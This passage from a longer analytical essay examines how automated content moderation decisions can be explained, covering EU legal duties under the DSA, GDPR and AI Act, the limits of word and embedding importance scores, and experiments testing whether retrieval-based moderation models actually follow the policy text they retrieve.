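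Babic and colleagues have a better answer on bias. Their standard covers how benefits and harms are distributed as well as the reasons in a single case. If a hospital has a rule to treat the sickest patients first but turns away Black patients four times as often as white patients, it must find out why before it can rely on the rule. A platform could likewise compare removals across groups, or swap the group named in a post and see whether the verdict changes. The writer of a single post has no access to such data, so this answer works only if someone else runs the audit.

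Babic and colleagues also acknowledge a limit of the court analogy in a footnote. If the appeals judge had evidence that the trial judge took a bribe, the motive would matter. Evidence that a classifier reacts to the word "immigrants" seems closer to evidence of a bribe than to evidence of a judge's ordinary leanings, because it gives a specific reason to doubt the decision.

Even a reason that really applied may not help the person who was refused. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model tells the family only about the assets. The family could reduce its assets, apply again, and be refused again because of the home.

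Arunkumar states the condition precisely. Let each reason R₁, R₂, … be a smallest set of facts that is enough for refusal, leaving aside what the person is asking for. If Δ is the set of changeable facts that the explanation cites, then changing those facts can reverse the decision only if

Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

The explanation must include at least one element of each reason. Here R₁ contains the assets and R₂ the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets includes nothing from R₂.

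Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules for computer access and public benefits. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that fully covered at least one true reason still left out so much that no change to the cited facts would have reversed the refusal. The strongest commercial models did much better, citing enough facts to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of these refusals. Asking the models for every applicable rule also helped. Moderation policies are similar because breaking any one rule is usually enough for removal. If a post contains an insult and a threat, a notice that cites only the insult could be true, but a user who deletes the insult and reposts could have the post removed again for the threat.

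### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) largely follows the court model. Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content as illegal or contrary to their terms. The duty covers removing or demoting content, suspending payments and closing accounts. It does not apply when the content is deceptive high-volume commercial content, when an authority ordered the restriction, or when the service has no electronic contact details for the user.

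Article 17(3) lists the minimum contents. The table shows what each kind of explanation could contribute.

| Required content | Word scores | Retrieved rule |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | No | No |
| (b) The facts and circumstances on which the platform relied, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a report or on its own initiative | In part: they can point to the wording | No |
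| (c) Where applicable, the use of automated means in the decision, including whether they detected the content | No | No |
| (d) For allegedly illegal content, the legal ground and why the content is illegal on that ground | No | The ground only, if the library contains the law |
| (e) For a breach of the terms, the contractual ground and why the content conflicts with it | No | The ground only |
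| (f) The ways to seek redress, such as a complaint, out-of-court settlement or a court case | No | No |

Neither a retrieved rule nor word scores are enough on their own. The rule contributes more, because items (d) and (e) require a ground, which word scores can't supply. But both items also require an explanation of why the post falls under that ground, and someone has to write it.

A single sentence saying that software detected the post and decided to remove it without human review would satisfy the wording of item (c). The item does not mention weights, scores or prompts.

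The harder question is what it means for a platform to rely on a ground. The text allows two readings. The platform's lawyer could argue that it relies on whatever ground it puts forward and will defend on appeal, while a user could argue that nobody relied on a clause that played no part in the decision. Article 17(4) does rule out very vague notices, because the information must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and must allow the user to seek redress effectively. For example, "You violated our community standards" would not let the writer of the running post find the exception.

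Article 20 requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users appeal through an internal complaint system and to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. Neither word scores nor a retrieved rule can satisfy this duty, though either could help the person who reviews the complaint. Article 15 requires regular reports on the system as a whole, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, which local explanations do not supply.

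### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires something closer to the real process. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorization by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A retrieved rule or a word score may help someone prepare that challenge, but it doesn't provide the human intervention.

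Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Closing an account that someone relies on for income is probably significant enough to count, but removing one casual comment may not be. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court applied Article 22 to X's automatic restriction of Danny Mekić's account, which he used for work.

A decision may still fall under these rules even if a person quickly approves it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that computing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. The same argument could apply to a platform whose moderators nearly always follow the classifier's score.

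The court interpreted Article 15(1)(h) in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

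The words "actually applied" are a problem for the view that only the stated ground matters. A retrieved rule is easy to understand, but it would satisfy this duty only if the system used it. The embedding classifier's formula and weights would fail because users could not understand them. A well-tested deletion result might come closest. In the earlier example, the platform could tell the writer that without "vermin" the post would have scored below the removal threshold. This reading extends the ruling, since the court was discussing financial data, not the words of a post. The platform would probably also have to describe the general procedure.

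A retrieved rule is therefore the better starting point for an explanation under the DSA, which requires that the user learn the ground for the decision. The GDPR requires that the user learn how the system reached its result, so a counterfactual about the post is the better starting point there.

The court also limited trade secrecy as a defence. A company that claims it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side. A platform could not refuse to explain a decision solely because another company owns the encoder.

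### The AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. Content moderation is not on the list. The list does include systems intended to influence elections, but an ordinary moderation system does not have that purpose.

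The EU's 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for the systems in Annex III until December 2027 at the latest. The timetable makes little difference to social media users, because Article 86 does not normally cover the removal of a post. Where it does apply, a list of word scores or a retrieved rule would meet at most part of its requirements.

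### What platforms file

The DSA requires online platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. Platforms mark each decision as fully, partially or not automated and fill in text boxes for the facts and the ground. The form has no separate field for a classifier's score or a retrieved passage. For most removals in the database, platforms cite their own terms, so item (e) matters most in practice.

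*The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) examined all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, and much of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) studied 156 million statements from two months and found that platforms detected and decided most cases by automated means, although X reported using no automation.

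Kaushal and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, drew on 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database leaves platforms a lot of discretion over how much they disclose. All three studies cover the first few months, when platforms were still adapting. The notices users received may also have been more specific than the database entries. A more fundamental problem is that a statement can be filled in correctly and still cite a ground that was not the basis for the decision, which no study of the statements alone could detect.

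### Platforms shift to language models

These questions matter more as language models take over moderation from people. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that by June AI was doing half of Meta's content review.

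Meta also introduced an AI assistant meant to help users see why Meta took down their content and how to appeal. Meta does not specify in its announcement whether the assistant reads a record of the original decision or writes a new justification from the policy. Either would be acceptable under the view in this section if the reasons were sound, but a sceptic would want to know which one the assistant does.

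Meta plans to keep people for the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. This matters because the court analogy assumes a competent reviewer. If the same language model reviews the appeal with the same exception missing from its prompt, the writer of the running post has grounds to contest the decision but no reviewer who can recognize the mistake. In October 2025, the European Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users submit explanations or evidence.

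Some Meta employees think the change has gone badly. They told *The Guardian* in November 2026 that the AI systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to correct mistakes (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still make those mistakes harder for users to correct.

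Outside groups are asking for both reasons and human review. *Content Moderation by AI Systems* (Fischman-Afori, 2024) calls for understandable reasons, review involving human discretion, and hearings for the people affected. In July 2026, the digital rights group EFF asked companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems for bias, and let users add context when they appeal. It wants human moderators to decide those appeals, which is stricter than the DSA's requirement that staff supervise them. EFF also accepts that automation can spare moderators from disturbing material. It doesn't ask platforms to reveal a model's internal reasoning in any of its eight recommendations, but the bias audits would address the main weakness of relying on stated grounds.

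The Oversight Board announced in October, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), that it would draft guidance for the whole industry. Meta created the Board to review its moderation decisions and has given it early, confidential access to the new system. The Board lists better explanations for users among the possible benefits of language models, and bias and invented output among the risks. It has asked for public comments on how to make decisions more transparent to users, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems.

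## Do feature importance scores show what an embedding classifier relied on?

A platform might tell the writer of a removed post that the post would have stayed up without the word "vermin". This explanation helps the writer only if the importance score behind it matches what the classifier did. An engineer can compute scores for the numbers in the embedding or for the words in the post. Scores for the embedding's numbers are exact, but they depend on a largely arbitrary choice of axes. Word scores don't depend on the axes, but they have other problems.

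### Rotating the embedding

When the final step is linear, each dimension contributes its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For example, if a two-dimensional classifier has a constant of zero, averages of zero and weights a = (1, 1), and the post's embedding is e = (2, 0), the first dimension contributes 2 and the second contributes 0.

Rotating both vectors counterclockwise by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0, √2) and the embedding to (√2, √2). The score is still 2, but the first dimension now contributes 0 and the second contributes 2.

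The same thing happens with 4,096 dimensions. A rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity matrix, so

(Ra)·(Re) = aᵀRᵀRe = a·e.

Every post's score stays the same, so its verdict does too. If the encoder ends in a linear layer, an engineer could build the rotation into that layer. The old and new systems would then make identical decisions, but their dimensions would be ranked differently by importance.

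Training does not determine which version is right. The penalty in Buckmann and Hill's ridge regression, λ|a|², depends only on the length of the weight vector. The rotation changes neither this length (1² + 1² and 0² + (√2)² are both 2) nor the predictions, so ridge regression on the rotated embeddings would find the rotated weights.

Lasso regression does favor some axes over others, because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 before the rotation and about 1.41 after it. But it can only select from the axes the encoder provides. Rotating the embeddings first could change which dimensions it selects and even what it predicts.

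Even on fixed axes, a reader can easily misinterpret the sign of a contribution. Suppose a dimension has a weight of −2 and an average of 0.5, and the post's value is 0.1. The contribution is −2 × (0.1 − 0.5) = +0.8, yet increasing the value would lower the score. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) requires a positive score to mean that increasing the feature raises the output. It proves that for smooth classifiers with continuous inputs, any method that meets this requirement must produce scores with the same signs as the gradient. For the log-odds of a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. In the paper's experiments, LIME and Shapley values could mislead even on logistic regression, so an engineer who wants to know the effect of changing a dimension should look at its weight.

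### Removing half the dimensions

Encoders can also perform nearly as well without many of their dimensions. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six encoders on 14 retrieval tasks and 12 classification tasks, removing a random half of the dimensions in each of ten runs. On classification, the encoders kept an average of 95% to 98% of their original performance. On retrieval, five kept about 95% or more, and Contriever kept 87%.

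Takeshita and colleagues tested whether this happens because the dimensions mostly duplicate each other. They trained an encoder so that its dimensions became less correlated, and the loss from removing half of them stayed about the same, which suggests that duplication is not the main reason. They then removed one dimension at a time and found many whose removal helped. For E5-large, an encoder with 1,024 dimensions, removing any one of 430 dimensions raised the average classification score. Each change was well under 0.001 on a score of about 0.714, so some of the 430 may look harmful only by chance.

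The axes of a real encoder may not be completely arbitrary. E5-Mistral has 32 dimensions with unusually large or small average values, and removing them affected retrieval more than removing 32 others did. In the other five encoders, removing such outliers had no more effect than removing other dimensions.

An engineer can use a ranking of dimensions to check the arithmetic of one decision or spot a faulty value. The ranking doesn't identify a property of the post that the classifier relied on, because the ranking can change even when the decisions stay the same. A high-ranked dimension may also be unnecessary, since a classifier trained without it might do just as well. To interpret part of the embedding, an engineer needs a direction, such as an autoencoder feature, whose meaning someone has carefully tested.

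Rotating the embedding does not affect word scores, because it changes neither the classifier's outputs nor the token vectors in the encoder's first layer.

### Two tests for word scores

Researchers usually test word scores by removing the highest-scoring words and then by keeping only those words. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label for post x, and let r be the highlighted words. The two measures are

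comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier needed the highlighted words, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words were enough.

In the earlier example, deleting "vermin" lowered the probability of a violation from 0.62 to 0.08, so an explanation that highlights only "vermin" has a comprehensiveness of 0.54. If the classifier gives "vermin" alone a probability of 0.90, sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.90 = −0.28. Both results look excellent, but sufficiency is so low partly because the explanation omits "ashamed", which counted against removal. An explanation can therefore score better on sufficiency by leaving out evidence in the writer's favour.

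*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this kind in moderation. The researchers collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had three people label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful and offensive posts, people also highlighted the words that justified the label, between five and six per post on average. The researchers then trained several classifiers and scored words with LIME or with attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each token. They took each classifier's five highest-scoring words as its explanation.

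In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) later trained BERT on the same posts with a penalty that pushed its attention towards the words people had highlighted.

| Training of the BERT classifier | Word scores | Match with people's highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
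| Labels only | LIME | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Labels and highlights (Mathew and colleagues) | Attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Labels and highlights (Mathew and colleagues) | LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| Labels and highlights (Eilertsen and colleagues) | Attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The match column is an F1 score that counts a highlight as correct if it overlaps enough with one made by people. For the classifier trained only on labels, removing the top five words lowered the probability of its label by about 0.44 on average. The words clearly mattered, but the results don't show how much the probability would fall if five random words were removed instead.

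Eilertsen and colleagues made the explanations look much more like people's, but sufficiency improved only slightly and comprehensiveness did not improve. They suggest that sufficiency can be negative because the rest of the text distracts the model. In the running post, that text is the condemnation.

People's highlights are also an inconsistent standard. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's agreement on which words to highlight in these posts was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For one post about immigration and Islamic culture, one person highlighted "idiot" and "refugees" and two did not.

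### Texts the classifier never saw

Deleting "vermin" from the example post leaves "Anyone who calls immigrants should be ashamed." Few training posts look like this, so the classifier's output may partly reflect the broken grammar. The word "vermin" by itself is also unlike a typical post.

Masking a text's most important words can give odd results. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) took the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" from a film review and replaced its words with a marker for unknown words, starting with the most important. The probability that the review was positive fell from 99% to 72% after three replacements, then rose to 95% when only "words" was left. They also found that the embeddings of masked texts moved away from those of ordinary texts as more words were masked.

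This can distort comparisons between classifiers. Crothers and colleagues tested two encoder-based classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on toxic comments from Wikipedia. They masked words in order of importance until the verdict changed, and gave a higher fidelity score when this took fewer words.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, averaged over both labels | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
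| Comments whose verdict never changed | 9% | 86% |

By this measure, BERT's explanations look much more faithful. But about 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment should rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa may score low because it still correctly classifies these comments as harmless after words are removed. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can compare explanations of the same classifier but not the interpretability of different classifiers. A platform therefore can't use these tests to choose the more explainable of two encoders.

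One attempted fix is to weaken words instead of deleting them. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) describes soft versions of both measures, which randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. Soft sufficiency keeps more of the numbers for words with higher importance scores.

The soft and ordinary versions of sufficiency can give opposite results. Muscato and colleagues computed both for ten differently trained classifiers on the HateXplain posts, using attention weights as the explanation. The two scores had a correlation of −0.46, and the classifier with the worst ordinary score (0.293) had the best soft score (0.092). Ten classifiers are too few to establish the exact correlation, but they show that the choice of version can change which classifier scores best.

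### Disagreement between methods

In the earlier two-word example, every method ranked "vermin" and "ashamed" in the same order, but the methods agree much less on real posts. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the word rankings from four methods. Attention and a simple gradient method agreed most, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. LIME's correlation with the others was near zero or negative, partly because LIME scores whole words and the other methods score pieces of words.

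Qureshi and colleagues also measured how far the classifier's confidence fell without the highlighted words. On English posts, it fell by 0.25 with LIME and 0.72 with integrated gradients. However, they had trained a separate classifier for each method, with a penalty that pushed that method's scores towards people's highlights, so the gap may come from the classifiers as much as from the methods.

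The rule for choosing which words to highlight also mattered. On posts that mix Hindi and English, the drop was 0.41 for both LIME and integrated gradients when the researchers took a fixed number of the highest-scoring words. When they took every word scoring above a threshold, the drop was 0.45 for LIME and 0.82 for integrated gradients.

By contrast, *PLEX* (2025) cites a study of misogyny detection in which Shapley values and a method that deletes words while varying their context were more faithful than gradient methods. A platform therefore can't pick an attribution method from the literature and assume it will be the most faithful for its own classifier.

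Defenders reply that the methods measure different things. Deletion, for example, measures a word's effect only in the full post, while Shapley values average its effect over partial versions too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an earlier comparison in which the typical rank correlation between methods was below 0.5. It argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and alter the text in the same way. Engineers should check that both conditions hold before concluding that either method is wrong.

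This reply explains some of the disagreement, but methods can also be wrong when the right answer is known. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) set the weights of an image network by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours. Every pixel in the coloured patches mattered equally, yet the methods disagreed. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to others of a similar colour. The test used images, so it does not show how often such errors occur with text.

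### Negation and quotation

A list of word scores leaves out how the words fit together. "Immigrants are not vermin, they are people" and "Immigrants are vermin, not people" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. A negative score for "not" shows that the word lowered the violation score, but not whether the classifier connected "not" to "vermin" or to "people".

Quotation causes the same difficulty. In the running post, "ashamed" applies to people who use the insult, but in "Immigrants are vermin and should be ashamed" it applies to immigrants. Separate scores for "vermin" and "ashamed" do not distinguish these readings.

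Even perfectly computed importance scores may not show whether a classifier has learned an exception. Suppose classifier A flags an insult unless the post condemns it, while classifier B adds half a point for an insult and subtracts half a point for a condemning word, even if the two are unrelated. On a post that condemns an insult, the insult and the condemning word can get the same scores under both classifiers, although only A has learned the exception.

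| Parts present | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Insult only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Condemnation only | 0 | −0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value of the insult** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Shapley value of the condemnation** | **−0.5** | **−0.5** |

For a post with both parts, the two classifiers produce the same score and the same explanation, even though only A treats condemnation as an exception. An auditor who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which classifier the platform was using.

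Word scores also help little when a post is hateful but contains no hateful word. Dhara and Sheth found that for toxic comments their classifier missed, the scores were weak and spread thinly over the text, so a moderator could not tell from them what the classifier had misread.

### What the scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general version of this problem. Their theorem concerns someone who sees only a feature's score and has to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the example, such as whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. It has four conditions:

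1. The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
2. The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The feature can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question.
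4. The set of possible models is rich enough to include ones with either behaviour near the example and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, any rule for deciding from the score alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the chance of recognizing one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of recognizing the other. Both are worst cases over all possible models. Tossing a coin instead of using the score gives 0.5 for each, which reaches this limit.

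A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the example be x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Suppose two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example. The first model's output rises steadily, while the second's rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls. Both models give the feature a score of 1, even though near the example the first output is rising and the second is falling. The proof extends this by adjusting a model far from the example until the feature's score takes any desired value.

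The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not prove that the scores fail on every real classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks to test the scores, using five tabular and three image datasets but no text. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better.

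How far the theorem applies to an embedding classifier depends on what the engineer scores. It is relevant to integrated gradients for token vectors, because the numbers in those vectors vary continuously and pass through a neural network. It does not cover the dimensions of a linear final step, because anyone who knows the baseline can recover the weights from the contributions. It also does not directly cover Shapley values for whole words, because a word is either present or absent, but classifiers A and B show that the same kind of failure is possible there. Deletion scores fall outside the theorem because they are not complete. They measure only how the output changes when someone removes a word, but they measure that correctly.

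### Phrases, interactions and direct tests

Defenders of feature importance accept many of these failures but argue that they come from scoring single words. One remedy is to score larger units, such as sentences. Zafar and colleagues trained film-review classifiers that gave the same predictions and differed only in their random starting weights. The top-ranked sentences overlapped more between classifiers than the top-ranked words did. The researchers also replaced the trained final layers with random weights, which should change the explanations. Sentence scores changed more than word scores did. In almost half the cases, the top-ranked quarter of the text after the replacement shared nothing with the top-ranked quarter before it.

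Sentence scores don't help with the example post because it has only one sentence. An engineer could instead score phrases, such as "calls immigrants vermin" and "should be ashamed". In other posts, this would keep "not" together with the word it negates and produce fewer broken texts. But the two phrases would still get separate scores, which wouldn't show how the condemnation relates to the insult.

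Interaction scores measure that relation. For two words, the interaction is the effect of having both, beyond the sum of their separate effects:

I = s(both) − s(first only) − s(second only) + s(neither).

With the earlier log-odds for "vermin" and "ashamed", the interaction is 0.5 − 1.5 + 2.5 − 2.0 = −0.5. Without it, the log-odds would have been 1.0. The post stays up only if the log-odds are below 0, so the interaction would have to be below −1.0, more than twice as strong, to keep the post up.

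Interaction scores also separate the two invented classifiers. The interaction is −1 for A, which has the exception, and 0 for B, which does not. Computing it for every pair of words takes 37 runs for the eight-word post and 466 for a post of 30 words. This is practical for an embedding classifier, but few users would read the longer post's 435 pair scores. The method still relies on deleting words, and an exception may depend on more than two words.

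The most convincing reply is to test the classifier directly on pairs of posts. For the running post, an engineer can replace "ashamed" with "applauded" and compare the scores. Both versions read naturally, but only the second violates the policy. If the scores are nearly the same, the classifier isn't distinguishing condemnation from approval. If the second scores much higher, condemnation does lower the score, but not enough. The engineer should repeat the test with other insults, groups and ways of condemning, since one pair might show only the effect of the word "applauded".

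Bilodeau and colleagues give this approach a guarantee that they prove attribution scores lack. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and the engineer wants to detect whether it ever exceeds ε within a distance δ. With n randomly chosen tests, the procedure never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

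For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tests of a single feature give a 92% chance. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of tests at roughly 20,000. An embedding classifier that takes 10 milliseconds per post could run 20,000 tests in under four minutes.

The guarantee applies to numerical features, and nobody can list every way of condemning an insult. Pair tests also cover only the behaviour the engineer thought to check. A moderation policy helps the engineer choose what to test, because each exception in it suggests a set of pairs. The pairs show whether the classifier's decisions are consistent with those exceptions, but not whether the exceptions played a part in the decisions.

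## Does the verdict depend on the retrieved text?

A retrieved rule explains a verdict only if the model would have decided differently without it, or with a different rule in its place. Otherwise the verdict may rest on a general idea of hate speech that the model learned in training. The Class-RAG and Contextual Policy Engine papers both tested this by changing the retrieved text, and their results differed.

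### Reversing the labels

Meta's Class-RAG system gives its language model two safe and two unsafe examples for each text. Chen and colleagues swapped the safe and unsafe labels throughout the example library and removed the stored explanations. A model that judges by the examples should then reverse its verdicts too.

| Correct label | Test texts | Verdicts that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
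| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 | 12.29% |

The reversed examples made the model flag almost every harmless text but rarely made it accept a harmful one. The verdicts on harmless texts therefore depended on the examples, while those on harmful texts came largely from the model's training.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, the model they started from, but they did not test this. Their own fine-tuning on 61,128 labelled prompts from the same collection as the test texts could have had the same effect. A third possibility is that the model flags a text whenever either the examples or its training point to harm.

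Whichever is right, an unsafe example is a poor explanation for most correct removals, since the model would have flagged the text even if that example had been labelled "safe". It may be a better explanation for a false alarm. The result also casts doubt on the correction suggested earlier of adding permitted posts that condemn an insult. If the model's training leads it to treat "Anyone who calls immigrants vermin should be ashamed" as hateful, a few permitted examples may not change the verdict. Chen and colleagues list poor adherence to safe examples as a weakness to work on.

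Nobody could have seen this from the system's ordinary output. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned without retrieval separated the safe and unsafe test texts just as well as Class-RAG did. When the retrieved examples are correctly labeled, they and the model's training nearly always lead to the same verdict, so only a test in which they conflict can show which one the verdict depends on.

The examples also mattered more on prompts unlike the training data. With eight examples instead of none, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.303 to 0.721 on those prompts, but only from 0.932 to 0.980 on prompts that resembled the training data.

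### Editing the policy

The Contextual Policy Engine retrieves written rules. Its developers first added Trump voters, homeless people, and furries (people who identify with animal characters that have human traits) to the policy's list of protected groups. They wrote 460 test sentences about each group, of which 354 were attacks. *Classification is a RAG problem* reports that the engine reached an F1 score of 0.972 on these sentences.

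This is weak evidence that the engine followed the new text, because a general idea of abuse is enough to classify most of these sentences correctly. OpenAI's moderation service, which never received the edited policy, still scored 0.968 with all its harm categories switched on and 0.923 with only the hate categories.

The next experiment was a better test because it used rules that go against a general idea of abuse. The developers exempted one group at a time, so that the rules permitted attacks on that group.

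| Policy | Correct on the exempted group | Attacks on Trump voters detected | Attacks on furries detected | Attacks on homeless people detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three protected | – | 94.07% | 98.59% | 98.87% |
| Trump voters exempt | 97.17% | – | 97.74% | 99.15% |
| Furries exempt | 99.13% | 86.44% | – | 98.59% |
| Homeless people exempt | 98.48% | 85.03% | 98.02% | – |

The engine accepted nearly all the attacks that the edited policy permitted, so its verdicts depended on the retrieved text. Class-RAG mostly did not follow permissions. The engine may have done so because its developers had tuned it to rely on documents, and because a written list of groups is more explicit than four labelled examples. The choice of groups may also have made the test easier, because hate speech policies often leave these groups out. Exempting Muslims or Black people would have been a harder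 test, which the developers did not try.

When the developers exempted furries, the engine also became less accurate on sentences about Trump voters, whom the policy still protected. It detected 306 of the 354 attacks on them, down from 333, and correctly classified 80 of the 106 harmless sentences, down from 90. Greater leniency could explain the additional missed attacks, but not the additional harmless sentences flagged as attacks.

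The developers suspect that overlapping definitions or terminology in the policy explain why an edit about furries changed the verdict on an attack on Trump voters. The retrieved text isn't enough to confirm this. Someone who reported the attack could read a rule that clearly prohibits it and still not learn why the verdict changed. An engineer could investigate by comparing the passages that the search returned before and after the edit, and by running the unedited policy several times to see how much the verdicts vary without an edit.

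### Measuring dependence in a single decision

Both experiments describe a system's usual behaviour, but the writer of a removed post wants to know about one decision. Context attribution methods address that question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds text that caused the model to make it. A rule can support a removal without having caused it, if the post breaks the rule but the model would have removed it even without the rule.

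Suppose an engineer has repaired the search for the running example, and the system now fetches three passages:

- A, the ban on comparing people to vermin because of their immigration status
- B, a broader ban on dehumanizing comparisons
- C, the exception for posts that condemn such language

The engineer runs the language model with every combination of passages and records the log-odds of a violation.

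| Passages in the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| A only | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| B only | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| C only | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A, B and C (the actual prompt) | 0.5 | 0.62 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the platform still removes the post. The exception lowers the score, but not by enough.

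The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, as deletion does with words. A and B both score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and C scores 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. Removing both bans, A and B, would lower the log-odds to −2.0 and the post would stay up, but each scores zero because the other is enough to keep the log-odds at 0.5. Policies often state a prohibition more than once, so this could happen frequently.

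Shapley values avoid the problem by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. A and B each get 1.42 and C gets −1.33. The three add up to 1.5, the difference between the full prompt and the prompt with no passages.

Computing exact values takes 8 runs for three passages and 1,024 for ten. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) use at most ten runs per passage, or 100 for ten passages. They compute many estimates from different samples of those runs and average them, which brings the result closer to the exact values.

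Like LIME, Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite fits a linear surrogate model, but it removes random sets of passages or sentences instead of words, and it uses lasso regression. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences mattered. The method would therefore suit a platform that puts its whole policy in the prompt.

With only three passages, the engineer can fit the formula to all eight runs and leave out the lasso penalty.

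| Passage | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ban on vermin comparisons | 0 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| B, ban on dehumanizing comparisons | 0 | 1.42 | 1.38 |
| C, exception for condemnation | −1.5 | −1.33 | −1.38 |

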